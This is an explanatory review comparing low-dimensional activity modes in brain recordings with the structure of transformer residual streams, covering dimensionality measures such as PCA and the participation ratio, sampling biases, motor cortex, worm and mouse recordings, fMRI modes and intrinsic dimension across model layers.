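# Comparing low-dimensional brain activity with language-model residual streams

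## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

Neuroscientists can record hundreds or thousands of nerve cells at once, and they often find that a few shared patterns account for much of the cells' activity. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can make the same kind of measurement more easily because they can read every number a model computes while it processes a text. Some of them have applied the neuroscientists' methods to those numbers and found shared patterns there too. Whether the two findings are related depends on what each measurement contains and on what "a few" means.

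### Recordings and activity modes

A population recording measures many neurons or brain sites at once. Electrodes pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby cells. Calcium imaging films a fluorescent signal that rises when a cell is active. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a very large number of neurons.

*Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* describes the usual first step of the analysis for single neurons. The analyst divides the recording into short time windows and assigns each neuron one number per window, such as its spike count. With N neurons, the N numbers for each window define a point in a space with N axes, called the state space, and this point moves as the brain's activity changes.

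If the neurons varied independently, the points would spread along all N axes. In practice they tend to stay near a smaller region. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, illustrate this with three neurons whose joint activity stays close to a plane. Two directions span the plane, and each of them is an activity mode: a fixed pattern across neurons whose strength rises and falls as a whole. The activity of neuron i is then roughly a weighted sum,

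x_i(t) ≈ w_i1 · a_1(t) + w_i2 · a_2(t),

where the weights w stay fixed and only the strengths a_1 and a_2 change over time. In their own recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys, with 45 to 91 neural signals per session, 12 modes held about 73% of the variance. Most of the signals contributed to every mode, so a mode is not a group of cells. The same description works at a much larger scale, with brain sites in place of neurons: Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A dynamic gradient architecture generates brain activity states*, start from the observation that a low-dimensional space can represent the activity states of the human brain faithfully.

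The standard tool for finding modes is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. For two neurons that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other, PCA yields two components. In one, both neurons rise together, with a variance of 1.8, which accounts for 90% of the total variance. In the other, the first rises while the second falls, with a variance of 0.2. But PCA always yields as many components as the data allow, and the analyst decides how many of them to count as modes.

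### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)).

Here h(l) is the vector that arrives at layer l, and f is what that layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers exchange information. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

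The formula shows f depending on a single vector, but f also depends on the residual streams of other tokens. Attention, one of a layer's two parts, brings in information from them. The other part, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. The residual-stream vector can therefore change along two axes, from token to token and from layer to layer, and the second axis is called depth. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured the stream twice in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates. Measured this way, a text of 100 tokens would yield about 26 million numbers.

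Fernando and Guitchounts call each coordinate of the residual stream a unit, because it does not correspond to an artificial neuron in the network. It does not correspond very well to a recorded brain cell either. Each axis of the brain's state space belongs to a particular physical cell, whereas the axes of the residual stream are closer to an arbitrary choice. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. PCA gives the same variances before and after such a rotation. This is a good reason to compare directions rather than units. A residual-stream mode is a direction, or a small set of directions, along which activations vary together.

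### How many dimensions is "low"?

One way to count dimensions is to pick a share of the variance, say 90%, and ask how many principal components it takes to reach it. The share is arbitrary. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) avoids the choice by using the participation ratio, which neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers both use widely. If the components have variances λ_1, λ_2 and so on, then

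participation ratio = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …).

When D components share the variance equally and the others have none, the ratio is exactly D. For the two correlated neurons above, it is 2² / (1.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.2. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the ratio as a soft count. Adding a component with a tiny variance barely changes the ratio but raises the strict mathematical rank by one.

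The participation ratio can differ greatly from other reasonable counts of dimensions. Suppose that a data set has 1,000 dimensions, with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000. The variances sum to about 7.49 and their squares to about 1.64, so the participation ratio is 7.49² / 1.64, or about 34. Yet the 34 largest components hold only 55% of the variance, and reaching 90% takes about 470. Effective rank, another measure, is about 180 here. It uses the entropy of the variance shares, or of the squared singular values when the object is a linear map. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that such gaps arise because entropy responds more strongly than the participation ratio to a long tail of small variances. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the components counted by the participation ratio typically explained 70 to 80% of the variance,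 well above the 55% in this example, where the variances fall slowly.

So the same data have 34, 180 or 470 dimensions out of 1,000, and "low-dimensional" means little until the author names the measure. Even when researchers agree on the number, they can disagree about whether it is low. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, discusses a recording of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, in which 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance. The researchers who made the recording took this as evidence of high dimensionality, but Humphries observes that 128 is also roughly 1% of the possible number.

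Activity may also stay near a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the flat space needed to contain it. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, gives the example of grid cells, neurons in the rat brain that help track the animal's position. Researchers recorded more than 100 of them. PCA showed that the activity lay mostly within about six dimensions, and a method that can follow curves showed that, within those six, it lay on a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. Perich considers all three numbers valid answers to how many dimensions the grid cells have. A comparison between a brain and a model has to use the same way of counting dimensions for both.

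The two kinds of data also differ in how much of the system they capture. An electrode array or a microscope samples a small part of a brain region, while the analyst of a model has every unit and samples only the texts. Chun and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the participation ratio computed directly from P stimuli and Q neurons follows

1 / measured ratio ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true ratio.

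With 200 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true value of 100, the measured value would be about 40. This underestimate could explain part of any apparent difference between a brain and a model. Chun and colleagues derive a correction and apply it to both brain recordings and Llama 3.

### Low-dimensional in what respect?

The number of dimensions a researcher finds also depends on what they allowed to vary. In a language model, "dimensions" can refer to three different things.

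Recording one layer while running many texts through the model measures variation across inputs, whereas following one token's vector from layer to layer in a single text measures a path. Whatever the model has learned, a path of 64 measurements can span at most 63 dimensions around its average, even in a 4,096-dimensional space. Published analyses sometimes combine the two kinds of variation. Fernando and Guitchounts stack the vectors from all samples and layers into one table before applying PCA, so a leading component may reflect differences between texts, changes across layers, or both. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) average over the tokens of most prompts and follow that average through the layers. They compute their measures in the full space and use PCA only for plots.

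Sensitivity to disturbance is a separate property, which researchers test by changing the vector at one layer and observing the effect on later layers. For small changes, the Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a change entering a layer alters its output. For the update above, it is the identity matrix plus the derivatives of f. If the Jacobian amplifies changes along a few directions and shrinks them along the rest, the model's sensitivity is low-dimensional. Low-dimensional sensitivity and low-dimensional variation do not imply each other. Texts may differ greatly along a direction that no later layer uses, and barely differ along one where a small change would alter the next word. Claims about attractors are claims about sensitivity, since an attractor is a state or path to which a system returns after a disturbance. Watching undisturbed activity settle down is weaker evidence for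 an attractor than a disturbance test. Fernando and Guitchounts ran such a test by replacing the vector with points from a grid on the plane of the two leading components and tracking the activity in later layers.

A typical brain recording is a three-way table of neurons, time points and trials, where a trial is one repetition of the experiment. PCA needs a two-way table, so the analyst has to flatten the recording first. *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis* (Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic, 2024) shows that each way of flattening reveals a different kind of regularity. The usual way finds activity modes, which are fixed patterns across neurons whose strength varies freely over time and trials. Suppose a hundred neurons fire one after another, in the same order on every trial but more strongly on some trials than on others. Describing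 this activity takes many modes because no two neurons are active together, even though across trials it is a single pattern that grows and shrinks.

Variation across stimuli is different from both. Researchers isolate it by averaging responses over repeated presentations of each stimulus, and Humphries stresses that the result describes how cells are tuned, not how many dimensions the activity has from moment to moment. The two can differ within one brain area. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) found that, in alert rats, activity evoked by a stimulus had fewer dimensions than ongoing activity.

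| What varies | In a brain recording | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Averaged responses to different stimuli | One layer, many texts |
| Position in a sequence | Activity over time | Successive tokens, or successive layers |
| Repetition of one input | Differences between trials | Nothing: the same text gives the same activations |
| A disturbance | Stimulating or silencing cells | Altering the residual stream at one layer |

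Time in a brain recording could correspond to either token position or layer depth in a language model. Tokens come in sequence, as words do for a listener, while layers are successive steps in a computation. Researchers who describe the residual stream as a trajectory have mostly followed it across layers, and their findings may not hold across tokens. Trial-to-trial variation in the brain has no counterpart in the model. Brain recordings mix this variation with the response to the stimulus, so an analyst who does not separate the two will be comparing noisy brain data with noiseless model activations.

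### Three grades of claim

Suppose that the measures agree and the right kinds of variation line up. The resemblance could still mean several things.

Shared description is the weakest kind of match. It means that the same mathematics summarises both systems, as one equation may describe a pendulum and an electrical circuit. To establish it, a researcher has to show that the pattern is stronger than in a null model, meaning data or a network without the structure in question. Most work that applies neuroscience methods to transformers claims no more than this. Pandey and colleagues use the vocabulary of population trajectories "without claiming any correspondence to biological cognition". *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) goes further by matching parts. It compares attention heads, which move information between tokens, to brain regions, and compares the residual stream and the connections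 between heads to white matter, the brain's long-range wiring. But it calls the analogy "purely methodological". Fernando and Guitchounts call their programme a neuroscience of AI, meaning that it uses the methods of neuroscience, and acknowledge that transformers, unlike recurrent networks, have no inherent dynamics in time.

Two systems share information if a researcher can predict the activity of one from the activity of the other. The usual test is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from features of the stimulus. Here, the features are the activations of a language model that processes the same words as the person in the scanner. *The Mind's Transformer* runs this test with 21 language models and 13 intermediate states inside each transformer block, the repeated unit of attention and feed-forward network. Success would show that both systems carry some of the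 same information about the text. It would not show how either system obtained that information, because two systems that respond to the same sentence will share information about it however they process it.

Shared mechanism is the claim that the brain and the model compute in the same way. Supporting it requires causal evidence, such as evidence that comparable disturbances have comparable effects in both. It also requires that activity modes take part in the brain's computations, which neuroscientists dispute. Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of data, from a strong one, that it reveals the signals a circuit actually uses. Perich and Narain, in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, lean towards the strong reading, describing a manifold as "a meaningful biological entity", the range of joint neural activity that a circuit's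 wiring and the animal's behaviour allow. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, compare the manifold approach with an older one that explains behaviour through particular circuit elements and their connections. If the weak principle is correct, a match between activity modes and residual-stream modes is a match between two summaries, and cannot by itself establish a shared mechanism.

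### A residual stream in the visual cortex

One proposal that does concern the machinery is Kirchner's suggestion, in the blog post *Serendipitous connections*, to think of the ventral stream as a residual stream. The ventral stream is the pathway that carries visual information from the primary visual cortex to the temporal lobe. In the simplest textbook account, it is a hierarchy in which each area builds its output from the previous area's output, starting with edges, then flat shapes, then objects, then faces.

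Kirchner lists findings that fit this account badly. About 35% of the cells that carry signals out of the eye already respond to edges, long before the cortex supposedly constructs them, and cells that respond only to edges also appear late in the pathway. The cortex consists of six sheets of cells, which anatomists also call layers. In the textbook account, signals enter at layer 4 and leave from layer 5, yet layer 5 receives the same direct input from the thalamus, the brain's relay station, as layer 4. All of this looks wasteful in a strict hierarchy, but it makes sense if each area reads from a running sum and adds to it, so that early information remains available to later areas.

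These findings prompted the idea, so they provide only modest support for it. Kirchner also derives three predictions from the idea. Simple features such as edges should remain present in layer 5 throughout the pathway when a task requires them. The variability of a cell's activity should reflect all the preceding stages, not only the last. Layer 5 should sometimes cancel part of its direct input, as some components of a transformer seem to clear information from the residual stream. Kirchner reports no tests of these predictions and does not believe that the cortex's local circuits implement a transformer.

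The residual stream's most distinctive feature is that every layer of a transformer adds to the same vector, in the same coordinates. The analogy is loose here, because the areas of the ventral stream consist of different cells, and the post gives no common axes along which one area's activity could add to another's. Kirchner also notes that each relay from cell to cell takes a few milliseconds, and that feeding the input straight to the output upsets the order of events. Kirchner counts this against the hierarchy, but a residual stream made of neurons would face the same delays. Kirchner's proposal is about wiring and does not mention activity modes, and a brain wired this way could have activity of any dimensionality.

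### The claim that nobody quite makes

None of these works states that brain-wide activity modes correspond to residual-stream modes. They mostly imply this strong claim by using words such as "attractor" and "population dynamics", which suggest a mechanism to neuroscientists even where the authors intend a description.

The closest comparison is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It compares the function of a set of representations inside a language model with that of the global workspace, a proposed brain-wide system that makes selected information available for report and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place those representations in a band of intermediate layers. The researchers identify the representations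 with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which, according to the blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), measures the average causal effect of activations on what the model eventually outputs. PCA, by contrast, finds the directions of greatest variance.

To claim that a mode of brain activity matches a mode of the residual stream, researchers would have to specify both modes and show that, while a person and a model process the same new text, the strength of the residual-stream mode predicts the strength of the brain mode better than other equally variable directions in the stream do. This would show only that the modes share information. To show that they share a mechanism, researchers would also have to push each system along its own mode and find that later processing changes in corresponding ways.

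## How low-dimensional is brain activity?

The best-known evidence that a few activity modes can describe many neurons comes from the motor cortex, which controls movement. *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012) analysed recordings from four monkeys that had learned to reach for targets on a screen. The recordings included 469 neurons recorded with single electrodes and 364 signals from implanted electrode arrays. The researchers averaged each neuron's firing rate over many repetitions of the same reach, and each data set contained 27 to 108 kinds of reach.

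Single neurons looked disorderly. Their firing often rose and fell several times during one reach, and a neuron's preferences while the monkey prepared to move were almost unrelated to its preferences during the movement. To look for order in the population, the researchers kept the six leading principal components and fitted the equation

dx/dt = M x,

where x lists the strengths of the six components at one moment. They required each entry of the matrix M to be the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. A matrix of this kind can rotate x but cannot stretch or shrink it. The plane with the strongest rotation held 28% of the variance on average. There were typically two or three such planes, which together held 50 to 70%.

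So four to six dimensions covered more than half of the variance in populations of up to 218 signals. But six components can contain at most three planes, and Churchland and colleagues describe the data as high-dimensional. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* disputes what the rotations mean, but that dispute does not change how much variance the planes hold.

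Behaviours other than reaching might use other modes. Gallego and colleagues tested this in the motor cortex of three monkeys that turned the wrist against different loads, squeezed a tube, or picked up a ball and dropped it. A single signal's activity in one task correlated only weakly with its activity in another, averaging 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks. The 12-dimensional spaces that held most of the activity in each task were much more alike. The three smallest angles between the spaces for two tasks averaged about 8, 11 and 15 degrees. In surrogate data that kept the variation over time and targets but not the relations between neurons, the corresponding angles were very rarely below about 31, 39 and 45 degrees. The modes from one task captured 83% as much of a second task's variance as the second task's own modes did.

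The researchers chose 12 dimensions, but they got similar results with anywhere from 8 to 15. The finding extends the evidence for a few modes to more tasks, but those tasks all involved the hand and wrist, so the evidence doesn't cover everything a monkey can do.

The worm *C. elegans* allows a more complete test because it has only 302 neurons. In *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Kato, Kaplan and colleagues (2015) imaged 107 to 131 of them at once in each of five worms, for 18 minutes in constant surroundings. Three principal components explained 65% of the variance. Plotted on these components, the activity repeatedly followed a loop, and different parts of the loop matched the commands for crawling forward, reversing and turning. The researchers established this by imaging selected neurons in other worms that were free to crawl. For example,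 a rise in the activity of the RIM neurons accompanied about 90% of reversals.

The figure of 65% is affected by Kato and colleagues' choices to apply PCA to the rate at which each signal changed and to hold the worms still. They used rates of change because these gave more orderly paths than the signals themselves, but this means their percentage is not directly comparable with the 73% that Gallego and colleagues found for 12 modes. *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans* followed the same neurons in a crawling worm before and after a paralysing drug took effect, and found that immobilisation changed the correlations between neurons. PCA derives its modes from those correlations, so immobilising a worm may change its modes.

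### Modes of the whole human brain

Most studies of the whole human brain use fMRI, and researchers compute large-scale modes from it in more than one way. One way is to compute functional gradients from brain activity. Researchers measure how strongly the signals from each pair of brain sites correlate over time and put the results in a matrix. The gradients are the leading eigenvectors of this matrix or of one derived from it. An eigenvector is a pattern that a matrix rescales without changing its shape, and principal components are the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. A gradient places every site on a continuous scale, whereas older maps assigned each site to one of several separate networks.

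Other methods start from anatomy. Cabral and Sun (2026), in *Beyond networks*, describe two of them: geometric modes, which come from the shape of the cortical surface, and connectome harmonics, which come from the brain's wiring. Both rely on a Laplacian, an operation that measures how much a pattern differs between neighbouring sites. If A_ij is the strength of the connection between sites i and j, the Laplacian L turns a pattern ψ into

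(Lψ)_i = Σ_j A_ij (ψ_i − ψ_j),

and the harmonics are the patterns for which Lψ = λψ. Three regions in a row, with equal connections between neighbours, have three harmonics. In (1, 1, 1), where λ is 0, all the regions rise together. In (1, 0, −1), where λ is 1, the two ends move in opposite directions. In (1, −2, 1), where λ is 3, each region opposes its neighbour. A larger λ means a finer pattern, much as the higher harmonics of a guitar string divide it into shorter sections.

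This calculation uses no recording of brain activity. The analyst then works out how much of each harmonic a recording contains at each moment. A good fit is easy to obtain. Because the three patterns above are at right angles to one another, any activity in the three regions, even random numbers, is an exact weighted sum of them. The same is true of N regions and their N harmonics.

The fit is informative only if a few harmonics are enough, and even then the wiring may not be the reason. Where fMRI signals change gradually across the cortex, a few patterns from almost any smooth set will describe them well. To attribute the fit to the wiring, a researcher would have to show that connectome harmonics describe the signals better than equally smooth patterns from another source.

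Cabral and Sun observe that most neuroimaging research treats these modes as templates for compressing data. They make the stronger claim that the brain resonates like a drum. A drum's modes each have a natural frequency and a damping time as well as a shape, so timing can be predicted from their claim but not from a template. In fast fMRI recordings from sedated rats, the strength of one mode oscillated with a peak near 0.2 cycles per second. Such peaks disappeared when researchers shuffled the spatial pattern across the brain.

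The shuffling test shows that the rhythm belongs to an organised pattern across many sites, but the pattern need not be a resonance, because a network of interacting regions could also produce an organised rhythm. Cabral and Sun also see the near-orthogonality of fMRI modes as a sign of resonance, but the rat modes they illustrate are eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, which are orthogonal whatever the data. The sustained oscillations are missing in resting humans. Cabral and Sun attribute this to heavier damping, which is possible but makes the hypothesis harder to test.

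They also suggest that the slow frequencies may reflect the brain's mechanical properties as well as neural rhythms. If so, some fMRI modes arise partly from the physical behavior of tissue and fluid, which has no equivalent in a language model.

Some brain-wide modes may simply reflect changes in alertness. When a person becomes drowsy or a mouse starts to run, activity shifts in many regions at once, and the shift appears in PCA as a strong mode. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) found such shifts in the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a treadmill in front of a blank grey screen. Activity switched abruptly among 5 to 11 states per session, and the switching was related to running. The average covariance between neurons was much higher over a whole session than within a single state.

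A mode that tracks arousal can account for much of the variance in a brain recording while carrying little information about what the person sees or hears. Language-model activations depend on the text and not on arousal, so matching the strongest brain modes to the strongest residual-stream modes may pair arousal with a feature of the text, such as grammar.

### Recordings with many dimensions

The main evidence against a small number of modes comes from the visual cortex. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice while showing the animals 2,800 natural images. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, which reanalyses the recordings, estimates that the responses have around 1,000 linear dimensions.

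Noise alone can produce many dimensions, so Stringer and colleagues had to exclude it. They showed the mice each image at least twice and measured the covariance between the responses to the first and second showings, where variation that did not repeat tends to cancel out. They counted a direction only if the neurons' responses along it were similar both times. The roughly 1,000 dimensions therefore reflect differences between images that the neurons responded to reliably.

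There was no clear cutoff between important and unimportant components. *The fractal brain* reports that the variance of the nth component followed a power law, roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α close to 1. It interprets this as a compromise, because a slower fall in variance would let the neurons carry less redundant information about the images, while a faster fall would make the code more robust. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found the same pattern in the primary visual cortex of macaques, but its data set had only 166 neurons, and it calls for larger recordings to confirm the result.

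Under a power law with α = 1, two common measures of dimensionality grow at very different rates as components are added. The previous section's example followed exactly this law, with 1,000 dimensions, a participation ratio of 34 and 470 components needed for 90% of the variance. If the same series continues to a million components, the participation ratio rises only to about 126, but reaching 90% takes about 237,000 components. Depending on the measure, researchers could conclude from the same data that dimensionality has almost stopped growing or that it is growing without limit.

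Manley and colleagues (2024) imaged up to a million neurons in the mouse cortex and found that the number of reliable dimensions kept growing as they included more neurons. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, used the participation ratio and found that it levelled off. They imaged the brains of larval zebrafish ten times a second while the fish hunted or behaved spontaneously. Each recording contained about 2,000 small regions, each probably covering several neighbouring neurons.

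Wang and colleagues also compared the whole set of variances, because very different shapes can have the same participation ratio. Variances of 7, 7 and 1 and variances of 9, 3 and 3 both give about 2.27, but the first set forms a flat disc and the second is closer to a cigar. In the zebrafish, the variances followed an approximate power law over a tenfold range. The researchers plotted the variances against each component's rank divided by the number of regions included, and the curve kept nearly the same shape when they used only a random subset of the recorded regions. They found the same in mouse recordings made with other methods. Neither random noise nor a simulated network with random connections produced this result.

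Their explanation places neurons in an abstract space where neurons with similar activity are close together. If correlations fade slowly with distance in this space, even neurons that are far apart remain slightly correlated, and a random sample keeps the structure of the whole population. A small sample can thus reveal the shape of the variances, but its participation ratio is lower than the population's because the ratio grows with the number of neurons sampled until it approaches its ceiling.

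Weak correlations are enough to create that ceiling. Dahmen and colleagues write the participation ratio of N neurons as

D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)).

Here v measures how unequal the neurons' variances are, m is the average covariance between pairs, and s is the spread of the covariances around that average, all relative to the average variance. Suppose that all variances are equal and that m² + s² is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.05, positive or negative. Then 100 neurons have a participation ratio of 80, so they look nearly independent. The ratio rises to 286 for 1,000 neurons and 385 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 400 however many neurons are added.

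Dahmen and colleagues measured these quantities in 26 recording sessions with 125 to 520 neurons each, and estimated that the participation ratio levels off by the time a few thousand neurons are included. They checked the method on calcium imaging of up to 10,000 neurons in the mouse frontal cortex. An estimate based on 275 of those neurons was, on average, within one standard deviation of the value they measured directly.

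Within a single state, s was much larger than m, so the number of dimensions was limited by a wide range of weak positive and negative correlations rather than by all the neurons rising and falling together. Dahmen and colleagues trace this range to local recurrence, the dense connections through which nearby neurons influence one another and, indirectly, themselves. Each fluctuation spreads along many routes, which strengthens some correlations and reverses others. When they simulated a network with weaker recurrence but the same v and m, its dimensionality no longer matched the pattern in cortex. They also tested more than 32,000 pairs of neurons for connections and found that the wiring patterns their theory links to dimensionality are common in both mice and humans.

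This evidence comes from recordings and models, not from an experiment that changed the connections in a cortex. If the explanation is right, though, a similar number of dimensions is weaker evidence of a similar mechanism. A transformer has no recurrent connections between units within a layer, so if its residual stream has as few dimensions as a patch of cortex, the reason must be different.

### Why the counts differ

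The recordings lead to very different answers, partly because the researchers did not count the same thing.

| Recording | Size | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey motor cortex (Churchland and colleagues) | Up to 218 signals | Reaching | 2 or 3 planes hold 50–70% of variance |
| Monkey motor cortex (Gallego and colleagues) | 45–91 signals | Wrist and grasping tasks | 12 components hold 73% |
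| Worm nervous system (Kato and colleagues) | 107–131 neurons | Held still, no stimulus | 3 components hold 65%, using rates of change |
| Mouse visual cortex (Stringer and colleagues) | About 10,000 neurons | 2,800 images | About 1,000 reliable dimensions |
| Mouse visual cortex (Stringer and colleagues) | About 10,000 neurons | 32 images | About 30 reliable dimensions |

The last two rows come from the same brain area, the same kind of recording and the same method. The researchers changed only the images, and the count fell by a factor of more than 30. The average responses to 32 images can span at most 31 dimensions around their mean, so the count had to fall. The measured count of 30 is very close to that limit, so it reflects the number of images more than the cortex.

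Simple tasks impose a similar limit even when the experiment includes many conditions. Neural activity usually changes smoothly, so two nearby moments, or two reaches in nearly the same direction, produce nearly the same activity and hardly count as separate points. Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli express this limit as an approximate maximum dimensionality. To calculate it, the analyst divides the range of each task variable, such as time or reach direction, by the distance over which activity stays similar, then multiplies the results.

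Suppose a reach lasts 600 milliseconds and activity stays similar for about 100 milliseconds, which allows about 6 distinguishable moments. If activity also stays similar over about 90 degrees of reach direction, the full circle allows 4 distinguishable directions. The activity can then have at most about 24 dimensions, whether researchers record 100 neurons or a million. Finding 12 modes in this task would show that the neurons use half of the dimensions the task allows, not that the motor cortex is limited to 12. A low count reveals something about the circuit only when it is well below this bound, and a richer task raises the bound.

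Small samples also bias the count, as the formula from Chun and colleagues in the previous section shows. Noise also distorts the estimate, but their method can correct for noise that is independent between repetitions if the experimenter presents each stimulus twice. The method multiplies values from the first presentation by values from the second, which removes the noise on average, much as comparing repeated images did for Stringer and colleagues.

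Early recordings were often very small. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* analysed 27 groups of neurons from the taste cortex of rats, with 167 neurons in total, or about six per group. Dimensionality grew in proportion to group size, so it was still far from a ceiling. The paper's theory gives a ceiling of 1/ρ² if every pair of neurons has correlation ρ. The ceiling is higher if the neurons form separate clusters, and estimates of it depend on the number and length of trials.

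Small samples of neurons are more reliable for finding the strongest modes than for counting all of them. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, recorded spontaneous activity in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques. They used factor analysis, which, unlike PCA, separates the variation that neurons share from the variation private to each one. They then counted the modes needed to explain 95% of the shared variation. Samples of 20 neurons yielded up to 9 modes, and samples of 80 yielded up to 22. The count also rose with recording time.

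The leading modes, however, barely changed direction as the researchers added neurons. The strongest mode, in which most neurons rose and fell together, accounted for over 60% of the shared variance. Gallego and colleagues likewise found nearly the same modes after discarding 40% of their signals. Researchers recording a hundred neurons can thus identify a strong mode well enough to compare it with something in a language model, but they cannot rule out weaker modes.

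fMRI has a further limitation because each measurement combines the effects of a very large number of cells. Suppose that 1% of each neuron's variance comes from a signal it shares with its neighbours, and the other 99% is independent. In the average of 10,000 such neurons, the independent parts almost cancel and the shared signal makes up about 99% of the variance, so the average looks orderly even though the individual cells do not. Averaging also removes patterns in which neighbouring cells move in opposite directions. Finally, fMRI measures blood flow, which responds over several seconds, so it would blur out the 200 milliseconds of activity in which Churchland and colleagues found their rotations.

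A low count from fMRI is therefore weak evidence that the underlying neurons have few modes. A high count is stronger evidence that they have many, because those modes remain detectable after averaging. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that earlier studies concentrated on the strongest dimensions, often because they used dimension reduction in their analysis, and that understanding the human visual code requires going well beyond them. Comparisons with language models can also be limited to a few leading fMRI modes, which are easier to measure and match, but the weaker modes may carry the information that distinguishes one sentence from another.

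## What low-dimensional structure does the residual stream contain?

The simplest way to look for structure in the residual stream is to run thousands of texts through the model and examine how the vectors at one layer are arranged in the state space. This method ignores how the vectors for any single text change from layer to layer.

### Dimension rises and falls with depth

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five open models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 units. They ran batches of 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens through each model and kept the last token's vector, which is the only one that can contain information from the whole sequence. For each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying among its neighbours.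 A thread wound through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although describing it with PCA would take three components.

The estimate uses only the distances between points. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a given radius grows as the radius to the power d, so doubling the number of neighbours requires a radius about 2^(1/d) times as large. That factor is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The researchers measured these ratios of radii around every point and looked for the d that fitted them best.

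The estimated dimension was on the order of ten at every layer. In four of the five models, it began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second, usually smaller peak near the last layer.

The main peak in dimension depends on what the models have learned. Untrained models lacked it, and it grew across the published training snapshots of Pythia. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of their texts, the dimension stayed low in every layer. This counts against treating a low dimension as a sign of organised processing, because the meaningful text had the higher dimension.

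Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read properties of a sentence from each layer. Information about sentence length faded at about the layer where the dimension began to rise. Probes for disturbed word order and for out-of-place words reached or came close to their best accuracy within the peak. Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and the prediction error, but this comes from only 15 data points across five models. According to *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), the layers whose representations of image captions best predict brain responses come after a phase of high dimension.

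Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found a similar rise and fall in six smaller models, with a peak of about 19 to 22 dimensions, or 1–3% of the number of units. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) reports an early peak in models trained on protein sequences, followed by a plateau of only 5 to 7 dimensions. It links meaningful content to the plateau, whereas Cheng and colleagues link it to the peak. They suggest that method explains part of the disagreement, since the earlier work averaged over all the tokens of a sequence. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) points out that every layer of a transformer has the same number of units, unlike the layers of many image networks, so comparing a transformer's layers is fair in at least that respect.

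A percentage of the residual stream's width is less useful than a count of dimensions, because if the count stays the same while the width doubles, the percentage halves. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), a preprint by Guda, measured the participation ratio of the leading directions on 224 short questions, after removing the direction tied to the model's predicted token. The ratio was between 2.9 and 7.2 across eight models, and it did not grow consistently from smaller to larger models of the same family.

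The choice of prompts had a greater effect. On a more varied set of 96 story openings, the comparable figure averaged 13.6. Paraphrasing the questions or adding clutter to them barely changed the count, but adding different questions raised it. The count partly measures how much the inputs differ, as with the images that Stringer and colleagues showed to mice.

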